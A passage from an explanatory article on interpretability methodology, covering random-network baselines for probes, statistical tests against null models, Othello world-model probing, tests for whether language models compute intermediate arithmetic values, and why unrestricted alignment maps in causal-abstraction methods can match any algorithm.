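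Now send the bits through a layer of m units with random weights, where unit i outputs ReLU(uᵢa + vᵢb). The four states become four points in m dimensions: h₀₀, h₀₁, h₁₀ and h₁₁. The points are affinely independent if they do not all lie in one plane, or equivalently, if the differences h₀₁ − h₀₀, h₁₀ − h₀₀ and h₁₁ − h₀₀ are linearly independent. In that case, a linear probe w·h + c can take any four values t that one chooses, because the equations

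- w·(h₀₁ − h₀₀) = t₀₁ − t₀₀
- w·(h₁₀ − h₀₀) = t₁₀ − t₀₀
- w·(h₁₁ − h₀₀) = t₁₁ − t₀₀

are three independent conditions on at least three unknown weights. They always have a solution, and setting c = t₀₀ − w·h₀₀ takes care of the remaining point. For the exclusive-or, the values are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

Suppose that the layer has three units and that their random weights happen to be (2, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, 1).

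| a | b | Unit 1: ReLU(2a − b) | Unit 2: ReLU(−a + 3b) | Unit 3: ReLU(a + b) | Probe: 1.2 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 − 1.4 × unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The determinant of the nine unit values in the last three rows is −5. Because it is not zero, the four points are affinely independent, and solving the equations gives the probe's weights.

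The determinant changes smoothly with these unit weights, so all nearby weights work too. If the weights come from a normal distribution, any three units therefore have some fixed chance q > 0 of working. A layer of 3k units then fails with probability at most (1 − q)ᵏ, so a wide random layer will almost certainly succeed. Without the ReLU it never would, because a linear layer keeps the four points in one plane no matter how many units it has.

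The random layer supplied nonlinear mixtures of the two bits, and the probe used the labels to find a combination of them that equals the exclusive-or. The same layer would let a linear probe read any of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, so the layer contains nothing specific to the exclusive-or.

The example has only four possible inputs, so the probe can be trained on all of them. If the activations for n different training inputs are affinely independent, which requires at least n − 1 units, the probe can fit any labels, including random ones. Its accuracy on new inputs depends on how well the random mixtures suit the property.

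### A test against many random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, revised 2026) turns the random-model control into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that a network with random computation would produce a finding at least as strong.

1. Choose a test statistic T that measures how good the explanation is. For a probe, T can be its accuracy on held-out data. For a saliency method, it can be how closely the highlighted importance matches the effect of actually changing the input.
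2. Apply the tool to the trained model and record the result, T_obs.
3. Create B null models, which keep the architecture but disrupt the computation that the tool is supposed to explain.
4. Apply the whole method to each null model, including the training of a new probe, and record each T.
5. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + the number of null models with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the trained model as one of the draws. If the trained model were another random network, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so p would fall at or below a threshold α with probability at most α. Without the added 1, a model that beat 20 random networks would get a p-value of zero, which 20 comparisons cannot justify.

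With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.040.

Many papers use far fewer random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches the raw dimensions of language models for readable features and repeats the search on one random version of each of three models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the random ones 0.60 to 0.68. The differences are clear, but with one random network per model, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, and the comparison cannot show how much random networks vary. In the random version of Mistral 7B, 11 of 175 features passed the paper's threshold, while none did in the random versions of the other two models.

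Testing several layers makes it more likely that one passes by chance, as with the salmon. BERT's base version has 12 layers, so a simple correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, which gives 1/240. B must then be at least 239 for any layer to pass. A single test needs fewer random networks. It uses the best accuracy across all layers as T, both for the trained model and for each random one.

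*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if all the weights are random. This is slightly too strong, because at a significance threshold of 0.05, up to one in twenty untrained networks would still pass the test.

### Film reviews, parts of speech and places

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. In the first, linear probes used the average of BERT's activations to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, with 1,000 sentences in total. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A random network's activations still differ from word to word, so the probes could probably do well by learning that "awful" is negative and "superb" is positive. The trained model's lead over the random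 networks grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a significant difference.

The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers significantly outperformed the random networks, and the margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information can already be read linearly from the token embeddings, and it remains after they pass through random layers.

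In the third experiment, the probes used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks above them. R² measured the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicted correctly. It was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 after the last random block. In the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null models.

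This result should also be compared with the embeddings' score of 0.45. Trained blocks that did nothing would match that score and so beat the random blocks' 0.38. Beating the random blocks therefore shows at least that the trained blocks preserve geographical information better. To support the paper's further conclusion, that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain, the trained blocks must also score above 0.45.

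### Choosing what to randomise

The geographical knowledge in Pythia's embeddings also came from training, but the null models in the third experiment kept it by design. The choice of null model determines what the comparison tests.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input | Does the finding depend on training at all? |
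| Blocks random, embeddings trained | The trained embeddings as well | Does it depend on what the blocks learned? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | When in training does it appear? |
| Shuffled labels | The whole trained model | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |

Researchers can also randomize a network in different ways. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) keeps the trained embeddings, draws the weights in the blocks from a normal distribution and varies its standard deviation, which is usually 0.02 by default in these models. In many transformers, blocks with very small random weights add little to the running sum, so the embeddings reach the last layer almost unchanged. Blocks with large weights can add so much that the embeddings become only a small part of the sum. A researcher could therefore make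 the null model easier or harder to beat by changing the standard deviation.

Checkpoints from early in training avoid this choice, because they come from the trained model's own history. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses them to study the table of vectors with which a language model scores each possible next token, training probes for 35 categories of words. The probes' median accuracy was close to chance at step 0 of Pythia-160M's training, and the categories became readable between steps 128 and 1,000. Each token has only one vector in this table, so the probes had to classify tokens that were not in their training data, and a random vector contains no information about its token's category. Random networks do much better when the same words occur in both the training and the test data.

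A shuffled-label control is much easier to beat. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort cases into three classes by the state of the evidence the model had received. Accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones, which is chance. This shows that the activations are related to the labels. But the film-review probes also beat chance easily, both on BERT and on its random versions.

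Some controls involve randomness but leave the model's learned information in place. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses each state into 64 random mixtures of its numbers. According to the paper, this measures how much information survives compression and is not a chance baseline, because the mixtures still come from the trained model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes random rotations among its possible null models, but they are useless for testing a standard linear probe. If w is the probe's weight vector, h is the activation vector and Q is a rotation, then (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h, so a probe with rotated weights gets exactly the same score on the rotated activations. Rotations are a sensible null for claims about individual units, because they mix the units.

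A result can look much stronger against one null model than against another. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish texts a model had memorised from paraphrases it had not, and tested the probe on held-out texts. They then subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe that distinguished two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. For Pythia-70M, the difference averaged 0.323 across layers, 8 standard deviations above the shuffled-label control. But a random version of the same model, which cannot have memorised anything, had an average difference of 0.188, more than half as large. Perhaps the paraphrases shared some choices of wording that the original texts lacked.

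The averages don't show how the gap varies by layer. The random network's gap was largest in the first layer, at 0.327, and fell to −0.042 in the last. The trained model's gap peaked at 0.643 in the fourth layer. The layer-by-layer comparison is therefore stronger evidence of an effect of training than the averages are.

### Ties and wins

If a trained and a random network get the same score, the property may be present in both, and the trained model may even have computed it. A linear probe gets all four cases of exclusive-or right on a model that stores the exclusive-or in a separate unit, but it also gets them right on the random layer with three units.

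A probe restricted to a single unit can distinguish the trained model from the random layer. It still succeeds on the trained model, but it fails on every unit of the random layer. A ReLU unit's output never falls when its weighted sum of a and b rises, so thresholding one unit is equivalent to using a linear probe on the original bits, which cannot compute the exclusive-or. Equal scores on the two networks may therefore reflect what the probe can compute more than what the model computes.

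Equal accuracy on the trained and untrained networks undermines the claim that the probe's accuracy is evidence of something the model learned. Testing an untrained network can also catch a probe that computes a general rule itself, which control tasks miss. The earlier probe that adds two copied numbers had close to maximum selectivity, so the control task didn't flag it. But if an untrained network carries both numbers forward in a linearly readable form, the probe will do just as well there, which shows that its accuracy doesn't depend on what the model learned.

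But this comparison only works if the random network carries the numbers forward as cleanly as the trained one. Suppose training has taught the model to copy both numbers to the position the probe reads, while a random network passes on only a weak mixture of them. The probe will then do much better on the trained model, and the p-value will be small. Training made this difference by teaching the model to copy the numbers, but the probe still adds them.

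Even if a probe does better on the trained network than on an untrained one, that doesn't show that the model uses the property. Rupa and Andy's probe used a direction in the fourth layer of Pythia-70M. When they removed that direction from the model's state, the gap in that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still reproduced the memorised texts. The average log-probability of the texts' tokens fell by at most 0.116, which makes each token at most about 11% less likely on average.

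## Did the model compute the value, or did the probe assemble it from copied inputs?

A random-model control can fail to detect that a probe is combining inputs the model has learned to copy. This possibility was part of a dispute about a small network that plays Othello, and two rounds of experiments settled most of that dispute.

### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of moves. The network never saw a board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To find out whether the network kept track of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. In *Emergent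 Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated the analysis with different labels. These are the probes' percentage error rates on the best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (2022) | Empty, black, white | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear (2022) | Empty, black, white | 25.4 | 1.7 |
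| Linear (2023) | Empty, mine, theirs | 63.0 | 0.4 |

The nonlinear probe's low error rate has two possible explanations. The network may have computed the board state, or it may have carried the list of moves forward and left the probe to compute the flips. The nonlinear probe did barely better than the linear one on the random network, which is evidence against the second explanation. But a trained network may carry the moves forward in a form that is easier to decode, so this comparison doesn't rule the second explanation out.

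Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. In those cases, the adjustment cannot have worked by replacing the moves with those of another legal game.

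Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was enough if it classified discs by owner instead of colour, as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Black and white alternate turns, so a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of its owner and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute from the two separately. In their tests, the linear colour probe was 75% accurate, close to the roughly 76% expected from identifying every empty square and picking the other squares' colours at random. The nonlinear probe had probably translated owners into colours itself.

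They also changed the board by adding the "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations. This led to 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change, which is strong evidence that the network represents the board and uses it. Their random-network baseline adds little, since its error of 63% is worse than the 47% that Li and colleagues report for always answering "empty".

High probe accuracy in the first layers is weaker evidence that the model computed the value. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for who owns each disc succeeds even on a network with only one layer. Who placed a disc is a good first guess at who owns it, and Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves. They also found that near the end of a game, the network often reached the right legal moves in an earlier layer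 than the one where their probes could read the whole board, so it may have a shortcut for those positions.

### Minimal pairs

In Othello, the board is known and there is an obvious way to test whether the network uses it. When a language model solves a word problem, it is less clear what the model should have computed and where. Merin developed a series of tests for such cases, starting with a digit copied from the question, which requires no computation.

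Merin used 77 maths questions to make sets of ten prompts that were identical except for the last digit of one number. Any difference between the ten states at the last prompt token must come from that digit. The minimal-pair probe subtracts the average state of each set before it reads the digit, which removes everything the ten prompts share. On new questions, it was right 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and 92% to 97% of the time in Ouro-1.4B. An ordinary single-prompt probe was right 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

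The digit is hard to read because it changes the state only slightly. In Ouro-1.4B, the states for the ten prompts in a set varied about 5% to 7% as much as the states for different questions, and much of the variation between questions lay along the same directions as the variation within a set. In bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers vary, an ordinary probe read the digits almost perfectly. A probe's failure on varied questions is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. The minimal-pair probe can't replace an ordinary probe for monitoring, though, because it needs other versions of the same prompt.

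### The copy ceiling

If copies of the inputs are present, a probe for a computed value may be reading the copies. Merin's first test measures how far this could take it. Suppose that a state holds a copy of digit a and a copy of digit b, but nothing that depends on both. A linear probe then gives each possible answer k a score of the form

u_k(a) + v_k(b)

where u_k and v_k can be any functions of one digit. The copy ceiling is the accuracy that a probe reaches with such scores. To measure it, Merin trains the same probe on codes that only mark which digits the problem contains, as in conditional probing with the inputs as the baseline.

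For the plain sum a + b, the ceiling is 100%. One set of scores that achieves this is

k·a + k·b − k²/2

With the digits 3 and 4, the answer 7 scores 49 − 24.5 = 24.5, while 6 and 8 each score 24. The right answer always has the highest score, because the score of answer k for digits a and b equals (a + b)²/2 − (a + b − k)²/2, which is largest when k = a + b. A linear probe can therefore read the sum perfectly from a model that has only copied the digits.

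Now let the label be the remainder when a + b is divided by 5, with all 100 pairs of digits equally common. For any a, each of the five remainders occurs for exactly two values of b, so knowing a alone doesn't help predict the remainder. The same is true of b. A logistic-regression probe with separate terms for a and b therefore minimizes its training loss by giving every remainder a probability of one fifth. (Equal probabilities already match the frequencies of the remainders for every a and every b, and the loss has no other minimum.) The copy ceiling is 20%. If a probe on the model's state scores 41%, the extra 21 points show that the state contains something that depends on both digits.

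A probe score above the ceiling shows that the model computed something, but not necessarily the sum. When Merin gave Ouro-1.4B bare additions, the probe's score for the remainder of a + b at the last prompt token was 37 points above its ceiling, but the score for the remainder of a − b, which the problem never needs, was 46 points above. The model had mixed the digits in a way that made many combinations readable, as random ReLU units do.

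### The operation swap

A generic mixture should look much the same whether the problem requires addition or subtraction. The second test therefore uses pairs of problems that differ only in the operation, such as "gave her 13 more stickers" and "took 13 of her stickers". It checks whether the sum is easier to find in the addition problems and the difference is easier to find in the subtraction problems.

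1. Remove from the states whatever copies of the inputs can explain, and the answer too where it could be mistaken for the value.
2. Measure the share of the remaining variance that a + b explains, and the share that a − b explains.
3. On addition problems, let D₊ be the share for a + b minus the share for a − b. On subtraction problems, let D₋ be the share for a − b minus the share for a + b.
4. Take the average, I = (D₊ + D₋)/2. If the model favours differences in every problem, this lowers D₊ and raises D₋ by the same amount, and the preference cancels.
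5. Divide I by N, the average share of the value that each kind of problem needs.

To decide how large I/N must be, Merin simulated 420 sets of states that contained copies of the inputs and a generic nonlinear mixture of them, but no term for the candidate value. The largest I/N was 0.19. The threshold is 1.5 times that, rounded up to 0.30. A value passes if I/N reaches the threshold, both D₊ and D₋ are positive, and the confidence interval for I lies above zero. The threshold depends on the simulated mixtures, and real models may mix their inputs differently.

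### The clamp

The last test asks whether the model uses the value. It is an interchange intervention restricted to the directions that encode the candidate. If h is the state on one problem, h′ the state on a partner problem, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the clamp replaces h with

h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

The rest of the state stays the same. If the model uses the value, its output should change to what the partner's value implies. Merin compares the result with a clamp of random directions, and also replaces the whole state to check that the position affects the output. The value counts as used if the gain over the random clamp is at least 10 points and its interval lies above zero. It counts as unused if the interval's upper end is below 2 points. Any other result is unclear.

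The directions for a sum overlap with those for the digits being added, so a clamp can change the output by swapping a copied digit. Merin therefore removes the copied digit's directions from U before clamping. In one arithmetic task, the clamp changed an intermediate result in 30% of pairs before this removal and in 2% after it.

This correction can remove too much. In small transformers trained to use a known intermediate value, one version of the correction kept only 26% to 44% of the value's directions. It detected use of the value in three of five models. In one of the other two, it detected no use, even though the uncorrected clamp changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

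### Checks on known cases

The first version of the operation swap compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variance. It failed its check at the token before Qwen2.5-7B writes down an intermediate result, where that result should be easy to detect. A probe could read almost any function of the two input digits there, so its accuracy for the sum couldn't be much higher than for other functions. The statistic I was 0.017, below the required 0.05.

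Merin finalized the variance-based version before testing it on new cases. It passed in Qwen2.5-7B, with a ratio of 0.65, and in Mistral-7B, with a ratio of 0.48. Merin substituted Mistral after a smaller Qwen model proved too inaccurate at the task to count. The variance-based version gave no false positives in 420 new simulations, but it gave one in 270 simulations of a different task, which was enough to fail the rule Merin had set for that task.

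The most useful check for the clamp is the earlier city-and-capital prompt, where the unwritten country is the bridge entity between the two steps. Across 1,038 cities, clamping the country to a different one at the city's token changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs, and a random clamp never did. Clamping at the last token, where the country is readable but unused, changed nothing.

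This shows that the clamp can find an unwritten value in a pretrained language model, but this case was easy. The country's directions barely overlapped with the city name's, so removing the copy left 99% of them intact. The lack of effect at the last token is also a modest test, since replacing the whole state there had no effect either.

In a harder case, the small transformers hold an unwritten value and use it eight tokens later. The clamp detected this value in all five models and gave no false positives in models trained on a similar task that doesn't need it. The operation swap also passed at positions where the value was present but unused, so passing it indicates only that a value is present. Of the two tests, only the clamp can show that the model uses the value.

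### An unwritten sum in Ouro-1.4B

Ouro-1.4B is a looped language model, which runs the same layers up to four times. Some researchers hope that the extra loops act as a hidden chain of reasoning. Merin gave it problems of the form a + b − c or a − b − c and had it answer directly, without first writing the value of a + b or a − b. The main measurements come from the token just before the answer's last digit.

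| Share of remaining variance explained | a + b | a − b | Needed minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition problems | 0.006 | 0.004 | D₊ = 0.002 |
| Subtraction problems | 0.001 | 0.008 | D₋ = 0.007 |

These rounded figures give I = 0.0045 and N = 0.007, and the unrounded ratio I/N is 0.63. The value passes the swap test. It still passes after a correction for carrying and borrowing, with a ratio of 0.57 against a recalibrated threshold of 0.25. But that correction reduces D₊ to 0.001. The first result explains less than 1% of the remaining variance, compared with 11% to 15% where a model is about to write a value down.

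The swap also can't show that the model computed a + b on the way to its answer. In an addition problem, a + b equals the answer plus c, so a model that found the answer another way and still held a copy of c could produce the same signal. Testing the swap before the model reads c would separate the two explanations, but the results there were unclear.

Clamping the first result changed the answer's last digit in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. The original rule, which compared a + b with a − b, classified the first result as unused. Merin later found that the same kind of comparison could barely detect a used value in the small transformers. Comparing with random directions alone doesn't settle whether Ouro uses the sum.

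### Sub-answers before a chain of thought

The second application is to standard models that write out their reasoning. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked when a model works out its results. In a typical problem, "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", B is the sub-answer. They trained linear probes at every token and layer and counted a value as computed once accuracy passed 90%. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy before the written chain was at most 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. During the chain it reached 100% and 97.4%. They concluded that models compute sub-answers while writing the chain, and that the chain faithfully reflects the computation.

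The weak point is inferring from a low score that a value is absent. When Merin repeated the experiment, the same kind of probe read one of the copied digits with only 0.59 accuracy at the last prompt token, even though minimal pairs read it perfectly there. Under the 90% rule, that digit would have counted as missing when it was present.

Kudo and colleagues also found that replacing activations in the prompt had little effect on the final answer, while replacing them in the chain of thought had a large effect. This is better evidence, but it tests whether the model uses a value from the prompt, not whether it computed one there. The chain repeats the equation "B=2+3" before solving it, so the model can compute B from the copy and ignore any value it computed earlier.

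Merin's tests neither found an early sub-answer nor ruled one out. Before the chain, the state combined the digits, exceeding the copy ceiling by 12 to 38 points. The operation swap gave unclear results at both positions tested. It had also given unclear results in the known cases, three tokens before a model wrote a value, so an unclear result is weak evidence that the sub-answer was absent.

We can learn more when the model answers directly, without a chain. Qwen2.5-7B gets 69% of these problems right. Merin used pairs of correctly answered problems with the same answer but different sub-answers, such as 1 + (3 + 2) and 2 + (3 + 1). Both equal 6, but their sub-answers are 5 and 4. If the model carries the sub-answer forward on its own, moving the 4 into the first problem should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is not the answer to either problem.

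The intervention replaced the whole state in every layer at all five tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer digit. It produced the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, while replacing the state at the token of the digit that differed produced it in 88% to 90%. The model therefore doesn't carry the sub-answer forward separately, and seems to read the digits at their own tokens late in the network. This fits the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues, although their probe could not have established it, because the probe read the sub-answer at the last prompt token with an accuracy of up to 0.58 (always giving the most common value would score 0.20) even though the answer did not depend on the state there.

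Pairs with equal answers cannot show whether the model carries a finished answer forward. In pairs with different answers, the same intervention produced the partner's answer about 8% of the time, below the threshold for counting as use. Most of the effect came from the "=" sign just before the answer. The model may carry a weak version of the answer, or copies of the inputs that it combines later. When the model does write out a chain of steps, we don't yet know whether it holds the sub-answer beforehand.

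### Scope and other tests of latent reasoning

Merin worked alone, on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and both applications use two-step arithmetic. The re-test of Kudo and colleagues covers one of their nine models and one of their five levels of difficulty. Merin fixed the rules in advance for most of the studies and lists the exceptions, but the one positive finding in Ouro depends on a difference of 0.001 in the addition problems. The two-hop result and the failures of ordinary probes are much larger effects, so I expect them to hold up better than the Ouro finding.

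Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI, two other model designs that reason in vectors instead of words. Both pass a few vectors from step to step before answering. The researchers used the model's own output table to turn each vector into a list of likely tokens, so there was no trained probe that could have learned to do the arithmetic. When they also let numbers from the question serve as inputs to a step, they found all the steps of a known solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered maths problems. As a control, they looked for solutions to other problems and found them in 2% to 8% of cases.

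Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions without knowing them in advance. Such a search can find an equation that fits by accident, so they changed one number in the prompt and checked whether the decoded result changed as the equation predicted. In the best case, a small Coconut model, 93% of correct answers had a solution in which every step passed at least one of three such checks, and 67% had a solution in which every step passed all three. This rules out many accidental matches, but they do not claim that the models use the decoded steps. Both designs also learned from written solutions, which may make their vectors unusually easy to read.

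*Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues) reached a similar result for a CODI model on three-step problems. The model stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six vectors. On longer chains, *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) could usually decode only the last intermediate value from CODI. The earlier values may be absent or stored in a form that the decoder misses.

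In looped models, a value can stay readable because the model keeps receiving the input. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that Ouro loses a concept at the end of each loop and derives it again in the next. In Huginn, another looped model, a concept stays readable through all sixteen loops because the model receives the input again in every loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) cautions that such comparisons can't show which difference between the models matters, because the models also differ in size and training data.

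The copy ceiling also applies to studies that did not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) trained linear regressions to predict the difference between two numbers from the model's state. The regressions were almost perfect at one token, and control probes at a different token failed, so the information is specific to certain positions. But a difference is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1. If the state at the first token holds both numbers in linear form, the regression can do the subtraction itself.

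## Do interventions show that the model does the computing?

A probe only reads a model's state, so even a perfect score can't show that the model uses what the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could read linguistic properties that the task did not require. In synthetic tasks, probes could even read properties that varied at random and had no bearing on the right answer. Results like these are one reason researchers began to change activations and observe the effect on the output.

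### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) test whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the activations. They first train a linear probe for the property. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, they replace each state h with

h − (w·h)w

which has no component along w. They then train a new probe on the changed states, delete its direction too, and repeat until linear probes do no better than guessing. If the model's predictions get worse, and by more than they do after deleting equally many random directions, the model used something that lay along the deleted ones. In BERT, the accuracy with which a probe could read a property did not predict how much its deletion harmed the model's word predictions.

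Deleting a property can show that the model uses it but not that the model computed it, since deleting a copied digit can change the answer too. Deletion may also remove other information carried by the same directions, and it may leave a nonlinear trace of the property. Swapping one value for another is a more specific test, because the experimenter can predict which new answer the model should give. Merin's clamp is such a swap, made along directions that encode one candidate value.

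### Distributed alignment search

To swap a value, researchers need to know where the network keeps it, and it may not sit in separate units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

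- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Giving h₁ its value from the input (1, 1) while the network processes (0, 1) makes the sum 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If h₁ stood for x₁, the answer would have changed to "true". Rotating the state back by 20 degrees makes its two coordinates equal x₁ and x₂. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from (1, 1) and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

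Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. Geiger and colleagues tested it on a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The right answer is "true" if w = x and y = z, or if w ≠ x and y ≠ z.

1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as whether w equals x.
2. Choose a layer and a number k of coordinates for the variable.
3. Start with an arbitrary rotation R as the alignment map. It turns the layer's state h into new coordinates Rh, and the first k of them belong to the variable.
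4. Draw two inputs, a base and a source, and work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the source. With the base (A, A, B, C), the normal answer is "false". In the source (D, E, F, F), w and x differ. Giving the base this value makes both of its pairs count as unequal, so the answer becomes "true".
5. Run the network on both inputs, swap the coordinates and rotate back:

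 h_new = R⁻¹(the first k coordinates of Rh_source, the other coordinates of Rh_base)

6. Run the remaining layers on h_new. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss and leaves the network's weights alone.
7. After training, calculate the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

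The tool can supply some of the computation itself in the sixth step. Gradient descent trains the rotation using the algorithm's answers as labels, so any rotation that makes the network produce those answers meets the training objective.

In a network with 16 units per layer, the method reached 100% accuracy when it matched the first layer to the algorithm that compares both pairs. The best alignment that used individual units reached 73%. An algorithm whose intermediate variable is the first object stayed near 50%, which is chance. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on training pairs.

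The second experiment shows how a perfect score can mislead. Geiger and colleagues took a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They proposed a variable for whether the first word entails the second, and swapping it in layer 9 was again 100% accurate. They then trained a second rotation inside the matched coordinates to find the identity of the first word, and 97% to 98% of those swaps succeeded. The layer had stored the two words, and the original swap worked because later layers could compare them. In the four-object task, the same check did no better than chance, so those networks had combined the objects into a relation by the first layer.

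### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

The two copied bits from the earlier examples show how an alignment map can supply a computation. Suppose a layer holds only copies of a and b, and later layers compute their exclusive-or, e. Someone proposes that this layer already holds e. A nonlinear alignment map can turn the state (a, b) into (e, b). The map is invertible because a is the exclusive-or of e and b.

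If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), their values of e are 1 and 0. After the swap, the base has e = 0 and b = 1, which the inverse map turns into a = 1 and b = 1. The later layers compute the exclusive-or of these bits and output 0, as the proposed algorithm predicts. The output matches the prediction for all 16 pairs of base and source, because the inverse map always sets a so that the exclusive-or of a and b equals the source's e. The interchange-intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, even though the layer has computed nothing.

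*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses the same change of coordinates to make a related point. The change loses no information, but in the new coordinates, setting a to 0 means copying b into the first coordinate. An invertible map can therefore break the link between a coordinate and a concept.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that this is a general problem. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that satisfies five assumptions:

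1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer leads the network to that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on each state identifying its input. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variable, and put the result in one coordinate while encoding the input in the others. After a swap, the coordinates contain the base input and the source's value of the variable, which together determine the algorithm's answer. The inverse map then only has to return a state from which the network produces that answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

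The fifth assumption covers swaps where the base and the source have the same value, so the swap changes nothing. The inverse map then has to return the original state, so the network must already give the right answer by itself.

In this construction, the map runs the algorithm, and the network supplies a distinct state for each input and at least one state for each answer. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that almost all language models give distinct inputs distinct states, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also proves this for transformers with random weights. In theory, a model with a large vocabulary may have no state for some answers, but the paper considers it realistic to assume that every answer has one in practice.

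### Matches with untrained and incapable models

A theorem about what some map could do doesn't show that training will find that map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore repeated the four-object experiment and measured accuracy on new inputs with three kinds of map: one that leaves the units as they are, a rotation, and a nonlinear, reversible neural network.

With rotations, the match with the algorithm was good in the first layer and much worse in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. This pattern suggests that the network compares the objects early. With the nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the comparison appeared to happen depended on the type of map. The nonlinear map also matched the algorithm in over 80% of swaps, in the best of five runs, on an untrained network with random weights.

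The language-model experiments used a task called indirect object identification. A prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Changing this variable should make the model name the other person.

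The paper tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task, but the nonlinear map aligned the algorithm with all four. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. In the two small models, it was worse after training, perhaps because training had made their states more alike. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer nonlinear map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start.

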